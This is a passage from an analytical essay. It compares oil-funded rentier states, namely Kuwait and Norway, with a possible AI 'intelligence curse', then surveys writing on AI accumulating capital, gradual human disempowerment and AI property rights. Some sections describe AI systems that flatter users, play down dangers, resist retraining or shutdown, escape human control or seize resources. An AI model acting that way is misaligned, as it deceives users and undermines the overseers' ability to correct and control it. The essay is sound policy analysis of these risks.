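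The name "intelligence curse" comes from the resource curse, the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to have worse governments and slower growth. Political scientists call a state funded mainly by income from such resources a rentier state. The economist Hossein Mahdavy observed in 1970 that these governments can expand without taxing their citizens, and so depend on them less. Later writers summed this up as "no representation without taxation".

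### Kuwait: secure incomes and a dissolved parliament

Kuwait has about five million residents, around a third of them citizens. Oil usually provides about 90% of government revenue, and nobody pays personal income tax. More than four fifths of employed citizens work for the state, often in heavily overstaffed offices. Citizens also get free health care and education, cheap electricity, interest-free housing loans and monthly allowances for their children. Salaries and subsidies make up roughly four fifths of government spending.

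Foreigners fill about 95% of private-sector jobs in Kuwait. They can't vote, and most must leave when their work ends. They do most of the country's work without any claim on the oil income, so their effect on Kuwaiti citizens is similar to the one AI and robots might have. But this arrangement supports only the citizens, who are a minority of the people living there.

Kuwait is therefore evidence against the simplest version of the curse. Its rulers have supported citizens generously for decades, even though they don't need most citizens' labour. Citizens' political rights have been much less secure than this financial support.

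Before oil, Kuwait's ruling family relied on taxes from merchants, who used this leverage in 1938 to force the ruler to accept an elected council. It lasted about six months. The political scientist Jill Crystal argues that oil income later freed the rulers from depending on the merchants, who gave up political influence in return for a share of the wealth. Kuwait still adopted a constitution with an elected National Assembly in 1962, when the ruler needed support after Iraq had claimed the country the year before. A later emir suspended the assembly in 1986. In 1990, while in exile after Iraq's invasion, the ruling family promised to restore it.

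In May 2024 the emir, Sheikh Mishal, dissolved the assembly again and suspended parts of the constitution for up to four years. Gulf Centre for Human Rights' *Kuwait* (2026) reports that the Court of Cassation has since sentenced many of the assembly's members to prison. In August 2026 the government barred naturalised citizens from voting or standing for election, according to Arab Times' *Naturalized Kuwaitis lose vote or poll run* (2026). The National's *Kuwait approves citizenship law amendments stripping naturalised citizens of political rights* (2026) reports that the same reform widened the grounds for revoking citizenship. Thousands of people had already lost their citizenship before the reform.

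Kuwait's government presents the revocations of citizenship mainly as action against fraud and dual nationality. But a rentier state also has a financial reason to limit citizenship. If it divides $60 billion a year among 1.5 million citizens, each gets $40,000. If it removes 50,000 of them, the rest get about $41,400 each. A state funded by income tax would lose revenue by removing citizens. Drago and Laine expect AI to have a similar effect on immigration, because countries would no longer need foreign workers.

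Most Kuwaitis have kept their incomes since losing their parliament, but two years is too short to show that their benefits are safe. The parliament often resisted benefit cuts, and the emir can now make them by decree.

### Norway: democracy and taxes came first

When Norway found its first large oil field in 1969, all men had been able to vote since 1898 and all women since 1913, and taxes already took about a third of national income. Drago and Laine quote Steinar Holden, an economist who has advised the finance ministry, as saying that the country also had a capable civil service with little corruption, a sound legal system and a critical press. Norway was already prosperous too, and the political scientist Terry Lynn Karl argues that its government therefore felt no strong need for a new source of revenue. *Oil Windfalls and a Conditional Political Resource Curse* (Bhavnani, Fasolin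 and Lupu, 2026) builds on her work.

Norway takes 78% of oil companies' profits in tax and owns stakes in many fields. It puts its net oil income into the Government Pension Fund Global. Parliament passes the law that governs the fund, the finance ministry sets the investment rules, and a branch of the central bank invests the money outside Norway. The government can withdraw money only through a budget that parliament has approved.

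Since 2001, Norwegian governments have followed a guideline that limits withdrawals from the fund, over time, to the return they expect after inflation. They first estimated this return at 4% a year and lowered the estimate to 3% in 2017. The fund was worth more than $1.7 trillion in 2025, according to Drago and Laine. A 3% withdrawal would be $51 billion, or about $9,000 per Norwegian, and it would pay for public services rather than individual dividends. The guideline lets governments spend more in a bad year, as they did during the pandemic. It is a political agreement, so a parliamentary majority could abandon it.

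| | Kuwait | Norway |
|---|---|---|
| Oil's share of government revenue | About 90% | About 30% |
| How citizens benefit | Public jobs, allowances and cheap services | Public services |
| Who does most private-sector work | Foreigners without a vote | Norwegians |
| Taxes before oil | Mainly on trade | Broad, about a third of national income |
| Elected parliament before oil income | About six months in 1938 | Since 1814 |
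| Parliament in late 2026 | Dissolved | Controls the budget and the fund's rules |

Norway shows that a democracy can share a huge oil windfall for decades. But its government gets about 70% of its revenue from sources other than oil, mostly the work and spending of its residents, and about half of employees belong to a union. Norwegians have always had the leverage that work gives them when defending their share of the oil money.

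### Oil and democracy across many countries

In a 2001 study of 113 countries from 1971 to 1997, the political scientist Michael Ross found that those more reliant on oil exports tended to be less democratic. According to Smith and Waldner's *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, this study made the subject a major field of research. But the pattern could arise even if oil did not harm democracy. Dictators might pump more oil than elected governments do, or a country's colonial history might explain both its dictatorship and its failure to develop other industries.

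Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, tried to solve this problem by following each country over time, with data going back to 1800. They found no evidence of a resource curse. Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed the same data and found that this was true only until the 1970s. From 1940 to 1980, oil producers and other countries became democratic at almost the same rate. After 1980, the other countries became democratic at more than twice the rate of oil producers.

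Andersen and Ross attribute the change to a shift in who received the oil income. Until the 1970s, foreign companies kept most of the income from poorer countries' oil. Governments then nationalised the industry or negotiated better terms, and rulers could use the income to keep taxes low, reward supporters and pay the army.

If oil income keeps autocrats in power, losing it should weaken them. Andersen, Hamang and Ross (2022), in *Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments*, studied 36 countries whose oil production had peaked and then declined for at least ten years. Ten years after the peak, 33 of them were more democratic. Many countries became more democratic in this period anyway, but after 15 years the gain was still about nine points on a 100-point scale relative to the general trend among these producers. Government revenue fell soon after the peak, while protests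 for democracy increased and elections became more competitive. This is some of the best evidence that oil income itself matters, although other events could have coincided with the peaks.

Smith and Waldner still doubt that there is a general oil curse. They find the problem overwhelmingly in the monarchies of the Arabian Peninsula, while oil producers in Latin America have become democracies since the early 1980s. They also argue that the small Gulf states distort the comparison through survivorship bias. Without oil and foreign protection, a place like Kuwait might have become part of a larger neighbour, so researchers can't observe an independent Kuwait without oil.

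Researchers agree more that oil affects autocracies and established democracies differently. *The Politics of the Resource Curse* (Ross, 2013), a review of the field, finds robust evidence that petroleum makes authoritarian governments last longer, but much weaker evidence that it destroys strong democracies. *The heterogeneous effect of oil discoveries on democracy* (Masi and Ricciuti, 2019) applied the method behind "synthetic Alaska" to 12 countries. After oil discoveries peaked, most of the 12 became less democratic than their synthetic counterparts, but those that had been highly democratic beforehand, such as India, did not. *Ballots over Barrels* (Swenson and Schmoll) attributes the threats to democracy in Guyana, which began producing oil in 2019, to ethnic division and winner-take-all elections rather than oil.

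Bhavnani and colleagues provide stronger evidence of cause and effect by comparing about 950 Brazilian municipalities. A national formula gives each a share of offshore oil royalties based on its location and population, so local politicians can't influence the amount. Where courts, auditors and councils were weak, more royalties helped incumbents win re-election. Mayors in these places hired more public employees and spent more on their campaigns. Politicians can therefore use public jobs to buy votes as well as to support people, which is a risk for any plan to employ millions of displaced workers.

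### Why elites extended the vote

In *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (2000), the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argue that European elites gave poorer people the vote in the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries because they feared revolution. The elites could have offered money instead, but poor people had little reason to believe the payments would continue once the danger had passed.

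Suppose a revolt would leave each worker $3,000 a year better off on average, after allowing for its costs and the chance of failure. The elite can offer to pay each worker $10,000 in any year when workers are organised enough to revolt. If they are that organised only one year in ten, the offer is worth about $1,000 a year, so they do better to revolt while they can. With the vote, workers could also set taxes in quiet years. If the vote is worth $4,000 a year to them, they will accept it instead of revolting, and the elite will avoid losing everything.

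Britain extended the vote in 1832 and 1867 after serious unrest. Toke Aidt and Peter Jensen found that European countries were more likely to extend the vote after revolutions in nearby countries. Historians also give other reasons, including that parties wanted new supporters and governments needed soldiers for mass wars.

Autocrats in oil states respond to similar threats, though usually with money rather than votes. Eibl and Hertog (2023), in *From Rents to Welfare*, compare Oman and Equatorial Guinea, which both had resource income of just over $8,000 per person a year from 1995 to 2014. In Oman, deaths of young children fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality fell only from 263 to 109. Oman's rulers had faced an organised rebellion in the 1960s and 1970s and used public services to win people over. Across many countries, they found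 that secondary school enrolment was 15 percentage points higher in oil states that had faced movements trying to seize the central government. They found no such effect in countries without oil, whose rulers had less money to spend.

AI could weaken these threats. In simplified form,

value of revolt = chance of success × gain − cost

If the gain is $20,000 a year, the cost is $3,000 and the chance of success is 30%, a revolt is worth $3,000. If the chance drops to 10%, it is worth −$1,000, and the elite doesn't have to offer anything. The chance could drop because strikes no longer stop production, surveillance identifies organisers early, or machines replace soldiers. Obedient drones would not change sides as soldiers in Petrograd did in February 1917, when they joined the crowds they had orders to suppress and the tsar fell within days.

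Drago and Laine cite research suggesting that scarce bronze weapons let small elites of charioteers dominate, whereas cheaper iron later armed large infantry forces and spread power more widely. They are unsure whether AI would make coups easier, because fewer people would have to agree to one, but a government could also build limits on the use of force into the software.

### Votes, abundance and timing

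People who lose their jobs would still have the vote, and in a democracy a jobless majority could elect a government that taxed AI and paid them. Acemoglu and Robinson's theory explains why elites grant the vote, but taking it away in an old democracy would require the cooperation of judges, officials and police, many of whom would lose their own rights. This is a good reason to expect democracies to do better than Kuwait. It is a weaker reason if AI can do the work of those officials, or if AI's owners can use their wealth to control what voters hear. Votes also don't guarantee a particular payment, as Alaska's dividend cuts show.

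A second reason for optimism is that rapid growth would make a basic income much cheaper relative to output. Even selfish owners might then pay for one to avoid unrest, and a country that did so would hardly fall behind its rivals. Drago and Laine reply that neither greed nor competition between states has a natural limit. Equatorial Guinea supports their point. Its rulers could afford to share, with as much resource income per person as Oman's, but still let most people live in extreme poverty.

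People could also secure their rights while employers and governments still need them. Norway and the democracies in Masi and Ricciuti's study suggest that institutions survive a windfall better if they are already strong when it arrives. Acemoglu and Robinson's reasoning also supports acting early, since workers win lasting concessions when they can pose a threat. Unions and voters could use that power to demand a constitutional right to an income, or shares in a public fund that later governments would find hard to take back. Eibl and Hertog note that established welfare programmes tend to last because cutting them gives opponents a cause to unite around.

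But Kuwait's constitution guaranteed an elected assembly. The emir suspended the assembly anyway, so a written guarantee also needs people who can enforce it. Voters may see little need for such guarantees while most of them still have jobs, and may have much less leverage to get them by the time the need is obvious.

### Where the comparison with oil breaks down

Oil eventually runs out, so even a rich oil state has some reason to educate its people for other work. Governments that relied on AI would have no such reason, because AI keeps improving. Oil states also need human soldiers, officials and engineers, and Kuwait's emir governs through thousands of them. If AI replaced these people and rulers still controlled the AI, they would depend on far fewer citizens than the rulers of any oil state do now.

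In other ways, AI may be less dangerous than oil. Most oil states were poor and had weak institutions when the oil money arrived, whereas many leading AI companies are in the United States, an old democracy with broad taxes. The evidence from oil gives less reason for optimism about China, the other leading AI power, because it is an autocracy. People can also copy AI models, which they can't do with an oil field. Drago and Laine want developers to build tools that make people more productive and give individuals control of their own AI, so that no small group collects all the income. But widely available models would not be enough to prevent that if a few companies owned the chips and power stations needed to run them.

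AI income goes mainly to private companies, as most oil income in poorer countries did before the 1970s. The evidence that oil obstructs democracy is strongest for the period after governments took control of that income. If governments tax AI heavily enough to replace wages, they too will rely largely on revenue that doesn't depend on their citizens' work. Giving citizens shares that pay them directly would keep some of the money out of politicians' control, as long as the courts still protected those shares.

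## What AI alignment can and cannot secure

Taxes on AI, public funds and citizens' shares all assume that people own AI systems and can direct them. Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue the aims its designers or users intend, which developers can't yet do. If they never manage it, AI systems may come to control part of the wealth that governments hope to share. Even if they succeed, the wealth will go to whoever the systems serve, which may not be most people.

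### When AI systems keep what they earn

Growiec and colleagues describe a "dual economy" in which people and autonomous AI systems each own capital. It could begin peacefully if managers who want more profit and market share let an AI system decide how to spend what it earns. The system could then gain legal personhood, make agreements on its parent company's behalf, or act through people who sign documents for it.

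Current law generally treats AI as a tool or product that can't own anything. But *Would You Marry Superintelligence?* (2026) warns that managing someone's property can quickly turn into owning it. Suppose a founder leaves a company to a trust whose AI manager reinvests every dollar of profit. The founder's grandchildren are the legal beneficiaries, but if the trust never pays them, the AI controls the capital.

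*Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) calls AI "artificial labour", because it works like an employee but its owner can copy and accumulate it like a machine. An AI system with money could therefore buy chips, run more copies of itself and earn more. Suppose all capital earns 10% a year. People spend 70% of their return and reinvest the rest, while AI systems reinvest everything. If people start with 99 of every 100 units of capital, then after t years

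human-held capital = 99 × 1.03^t

AI-held capital = 1 × 1.10^t

| Years | Human-held capital | AI-held capital | Human share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99 | 1 | 99% |
| 50 | 434 | 117 | 79% |
| 100 | 1,903 | 13,781 | 12% |
| 150 | 8,341 | 1.6 million | 0.5% |

Nobody steals anything in this example, and after a century people have 19 times as much capital as they started with. Growiec and colleagues expect the human share to shrink towards zero in the same way, but they don't model how fast, so the growth rates here are only illustrative. They add that income inequality among people might fall after an early rise, because people would receive a shrinking share of capital income, which is now very unequally distributed.

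A national dividend would shrink relative to the economy. A public fund with a tenth of all human-held capital would own 9.9% of total capital at first and 1.2% after a century. Its payments would still grow to 19 times their initial size, but AI systems would be bidding against its recipients for land and energy. If land and energy prices rose in line with total capital, they would be 157 times as high, and the dividend would buy about an eighth as much land and energy as it did at first.

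A tax could prevent this if the government could collect it. Suppose the government took half of the AI systems' return and gave the money to people, who still saved 30% of their income. AI-held capital would then grow by 5% a year. Human-held capital would grow by 3% a year, plus 1.5% times the ratio of AI-held to human-held capital. The two rates are equal when that ratio is 4 to 3, so the human share of capital would settle at about 43%.

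But the tax works only if AI systems report their income truthfully and hand over the money, or if officials can force them to. By then, other AI systems may be doing the auditing and policing, so redistribution depends on enough AI staying under human direction to enforce the law on the rest. In the last scenario Growiec and colleagues consider, AI takes all the capital and sets people's incomes as it likes, possibly at zero. They assume for the rest of their analysis that humanity avoids this, because no redistributive policy would matter if it happened.

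### Losing control without a revolt

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could also lose control without any AI system rebelling. For example, a retailer's managers might check every order that its purchasing AI suggests, while a rival lets its AI order stock immediately, wastes less and charges lower prices. The first retailer must then drop the checks or lose customers. Later, the same thing happens with hiring, investment and the choice of suppliers. Each change makes sense for the firm, but eventually nobody there makes the important decisions.

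Firms have other reasons to choose AI. When they hire people, they must pay payroll taxes and follow minimum wage and safety rules, but few similar requirements apply to AI. Once people expect a job to disappear, fewer train for it, so fewer could take it back from AI. Governments are also under pressure to rely on AI, because a country that keeps people in charge of its defence and administration may fall behind one that doesn't.

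Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies and governments serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but even more because both depend on human work. If that dependence ended, people might face what the paper calls relative disempowerment, in which they live comfortably but direct a shrinking part of the economy. Or they might face absolute disempowerment, in which they can't meet even basic needs. AI systems might outbid them for land and energy, or suppliers might stop making things for customers with so little to spend.

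Redistribution doesn't remove this danger, because people would then depend on a government that, like Kuwait's, didn't need their taxes. Companies can also use their AI profits to lobby against the taxes that fund redistribution.

Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring how many major corporate decisions AI makes, requiring human oversight of critical ones, and restricting AI ownership of assets. They would also tax revenue from AI and develop AI delegates to represent individual people's interests. They expect limits on AI to work mainly as stopgaps. Firms have more reason to get around a rule the more profit it costs them, and a country that was alone in adopting strict rules could lose influence to others.

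### The case that owners would stay in control

The researcher Tom Davidson objects in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that competition gives firms a reason to let AI make decisions, but not to let it keep the profits. The retailer's owners could stop supervising their AI and still collect the profits. Most shareholders today know little about how their companies work, yet they receive dividends. Even if AI systems earned wages, competition among many copies might push those wages down to the cost of running the systems.

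Davidson therefore expects wealth and power to become concentrated among a few people, rather than every human losing out. He also argues that handing decisions to well-aligned AI could be good, since the AI might make better decisions than people do. Honest AI advisers could warn leaders that they were losing control, and the leaders of a few powerful countries and companies could then agree to stop it. Davidson guesses that if developers solve alignment, extreme concentration of power among humans is about ten times as likely as all humans losing power.

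One reply is that formal ownership can outlast real control. Britain's tax authority is called His Majesty's Revenue and Customs. Medieval kings could spend the money its forerunners collected, but today's king has no say in how the government spends tax revenue. But English kings lost most of that power through civil war and revolution, so the example doesn't show that owners would give up control without noticing.

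Another reply is that property rights matter more when people can't work. A worker who loses her savings can still live on her wages, but someone who lives on dividends has no income if the courts stop protecting his shares. Owners might also knowingly accept a deal that is bad for humanity, such as one that made them rich for life and left AI in charge afterwards.

Davidson describes a way everyone might lose control. In this scenario, about 20 companies compete to sell AI assistants, and customers prefer the ones that flatter them and play down long-term dangers. People gradually come to think it is fine for AI systems to spend resources on projects of their own. Those who object use AI less, so they fall behind. The scenario requires AI that is somewhat misaligned but doesn't deliberately seek power. Davidson doubts this would last, because millions of AI systems would be working on alignment.

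As his criticism shows, *Gradual Disempowerment* doesn't explain well why AI systems would end up owning capital just because they manage it. That gap matters less to people who own almost no capital, because they would lose their wages and influence whether the profits went to AI systems or to a few thousand families.

### Whose aims AI would serve

An AI system that faithfully serves its owner makes its owner richer. So the effect of alignment on how wealth is distributed depends on whose aims the system pursues. For example, if a company asks its AI to raise profits, the AI could find a way to avoid $2 million in tax by moving profits abroad.

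| Whom or what the AI serves | What it does about the tax | Who gains most |
|---|---|---|
| Its developer | Whatever suits the AI company, which might want the customer's fees or fear a scandal | The AI company's owners |
| Its user | Avoids the tax | People and firms with the most to invest |
| The law | Avoids the tax if the scheme is legal, and otherwise pays | Whoever the tax and property laws favour |
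| The public | Weighs the company's gain against what the $2 million would pay for | Depends on who defines the public interest |

Aligning AI with its developers' interests could concentrate wealth the most, especially if a few companies supplied everyone's AI and could steer customers' decisions. Competition would limit this because customers could switch to a supplier whose AI served them better.

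If AI served its users, everyone might have an excellent financial adviser, but people would still start with very different amounts of money. If the adviser earned everyone a 10% return, a person with $1,000 would make $100 and a person with $1 billion would make $100 million. Someone with no savings would have nothing to invest, though the adviser might help them work out which benefits to claim.

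AI that obeyed the law would solve the problem of collecting taxes in the dual economy, since it would declare its income and pay what it owed. But it would not make the tax rates fairer. If a legislature abolished a basic income, law-abiding AI would stop the payments as reliably as it had made them. If a government's own AI obeyed the president rather than the law, the president could ignore the legislature and courts without needing officials to cooperate.

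AI aligned to the public interest might spread the gains most widely, but people disagree about what that interest is, and somebody would have to decide. Businesses would also have little reason to buy a system that sometimes put strangers' interests above theirs. Aligning AI to the law therefore seems the most practical basis for redistribution, provided that voters still control the law.

### The economic alignment problem

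AI developers also face pressures that alignment techniques don't change. They compete on profit and speed, which O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) see as in conflict with safety, ethics and sustainability. Their paper, *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, argues that people can hardly expect AI to serve human well-being if the economy that produces it doesn't.

O'Neill and colleagues draw on post-growth economics, which holds that rich countries should aim for well-being within environmental limits instead of higher GDP. They would treat AI as a shared resource, cap the use of natural resources, and favour AI tools over systems that act independently. They would replace optimising with "satisficing", which means stopping at a result that is good enough. For example, a hotel chain that only wants an adequate profit can keep its last receptionist, even though a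 profit-maximising chain would replace her to save $5,000 a year. If AI replaced most workers, they would support policies such as a wealth tax and a basic income.

Pueyo's earlier paper, *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence* (2019), reached a bleaker conclusion than Davidson's about the people at the top. Pueyo argued that the owners of capital were becoming unnecessary too, because automated systems already did between half and two thirds of US share trading. If firms no longer needed people to work, buy or invest, the harm would probably also reach managers and shareholders.

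Obedient AI can still do damage because its instructions come from firms under pressure to cut costs. O'Neill and colleagues go further, saying that building AGI in an economy devoted to growth would train it to pursue exponential growth. This is less convincing, because developers train models to perform tasks, not to raise GDP. Better incentives also wouldn't solve the technical problem, since a public laboratory with no interest in profit could still build a system that misunderstood its instructions.

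Giving up growth would also make it harder to replace lost wages, because the same transfers would take a larger share of a smaller output. A firm that settled for adequate profits could lose customers to one that didn't, so the rules would have to cover all competitors.

### Giving AI systems property rights

Kulveit and colleagues would restrict what AI can own, but Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, propose giving AGIs the right to make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as companies already can. They expect AGIs to be at least partly misaligned, and they think these rights would make violent conflict with people less likely.

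Under current law, a company can switch off or retrain any AI system whose aims differ from its own, which gives the system a reason to resist. Salib and Goldstein model this as a game. If neither side attacks, each gets 3,000 points. If only one attacks, the attacker gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. If both attack, each gets 1,000. Each side scores higher by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack, although both would score higher if neither did. A peace treaty wouldn't help, because after a successful attack nobody would be left to enforce it.

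However, courts can enforce small bargains. An AI system might supply a vaccine in return for computing time. If an exchange like this is worth 3 points to each side, 1,667 of them are worth more than the 5,000 points from a successful attack, and trade can continue after that.

The calculation treats distant gains as equal to immediate ones. Salib and Goldstein say that players who valued the future less would generally just need more exchanges, but sometimes no number of exchanges is enough. If each exchange is worth 0.1% less than the one before, all future trade adds up to only 3,000 points, and a player gains more by attacking. More frequent trade raises the total, to about 6,000 points with 100 exchanges a year and a discount of 5% a year.

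People must also have something to sell, and whether they do depends on what AI is short of, as in Noah Smith's argument about comparative advantage. Salib and Goldstein imagine an AI system whose only goal is to discover prime numbers. If it is short of chips, it may pay people to maintain its servers. If it is short of energy, it gains by seizing the power supply and letting people starve. Salib and Goldstein accept that their proposal fails if human work loses all its value to AI. In Restrepo's model, human work keeps some value but its share of output shrinks towards zero, so AI systems would have less and less to lose by ending trade.

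Salib and Goldstein also make an economic case for AI rights in Windfall Trust's *AI Rights for Human Flourishing*. They compare AI that can't keep its earnings to forced labourers, who have little reason to work hard or invent anything. They cite research finding that abolishing serfdom raised Russia's total output by nearly 18%. The comparison applies only to AI with aims of its own, because a fully aligned system would work hard without pay.

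In their example, AI systems with rights consume half of all resources, but the economy grows faster and eventually becomes more than twice as large as one where AI has no rights. If rights raised growth from 5% to 7% a year, reaching twice the size would take about 37 years. After that, people's half would be worth more than the whole economy without AI rights. In the dual economy, though, the AI share rises past half. Unless people can tax the AI part, human-held capital keeps growing at 3% a year however fast the AI part grows.

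Windfall Trust's article proposes taxing large fortunes, whether people or AI systems hold them. Legal rights might make AI systems more willing to pay, because they would depend on the same courts as people. But *Against Coercion* (2026) proposes giving each AI system permanent ownership of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and of the compute it needs to exist. A government then couldn't seize that compute to recover unpaid tax, even though compute may be one of the scarcest and most valuable kinds of capital.

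### Whether human property would survive

Trammell and Patel's forecast of extreme inequality among people assumes that AI does nearly everything while people still own it. In Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition*, the technology analyst Ben Thompson finds this combination odd. He thinks AI that capable would be more likely to escape human control than to remain subject to the property laws of 2025. He also expects that if it did create abundance, people's ideas about property would change considerably.

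If alignment succeeds, even very capable AI might obey its owners and the law. Misaligned AI might also respect property for its own protection. *Against Coercion* argues that AI systems would want a legal order partly to protect them from one another. But they could protect one another's property without protecting people's. Property rights can fail for one group while surviving for others, even when this harms the whole economy. Salib and Goldstein describe how the Portuguese Inquisition confiscated the wealth of merchants with Jewish ancestry, although this drove away much of the country's commercial class.

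Thompson's objection is strongest over a century or more, because alignment and property law would both have to last that long. It is weaker for the next few decades, because AI can replace most office workers well before it can defy courts and police. People who lost their wages in that period would still live under familiar property laws, and their incomes would depend on who owned the AI and how much governments taxed it.

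Thompson also asks whether it would matter who owned the robots if they could give everyone everything. It would, because robots can't make more land in a city centre, and their owners could refuse to share what the robots made. Voters could change the law to require sharing, as Thompson half expects, but they would have to do it while people still directed the AI systems that enforced the law.
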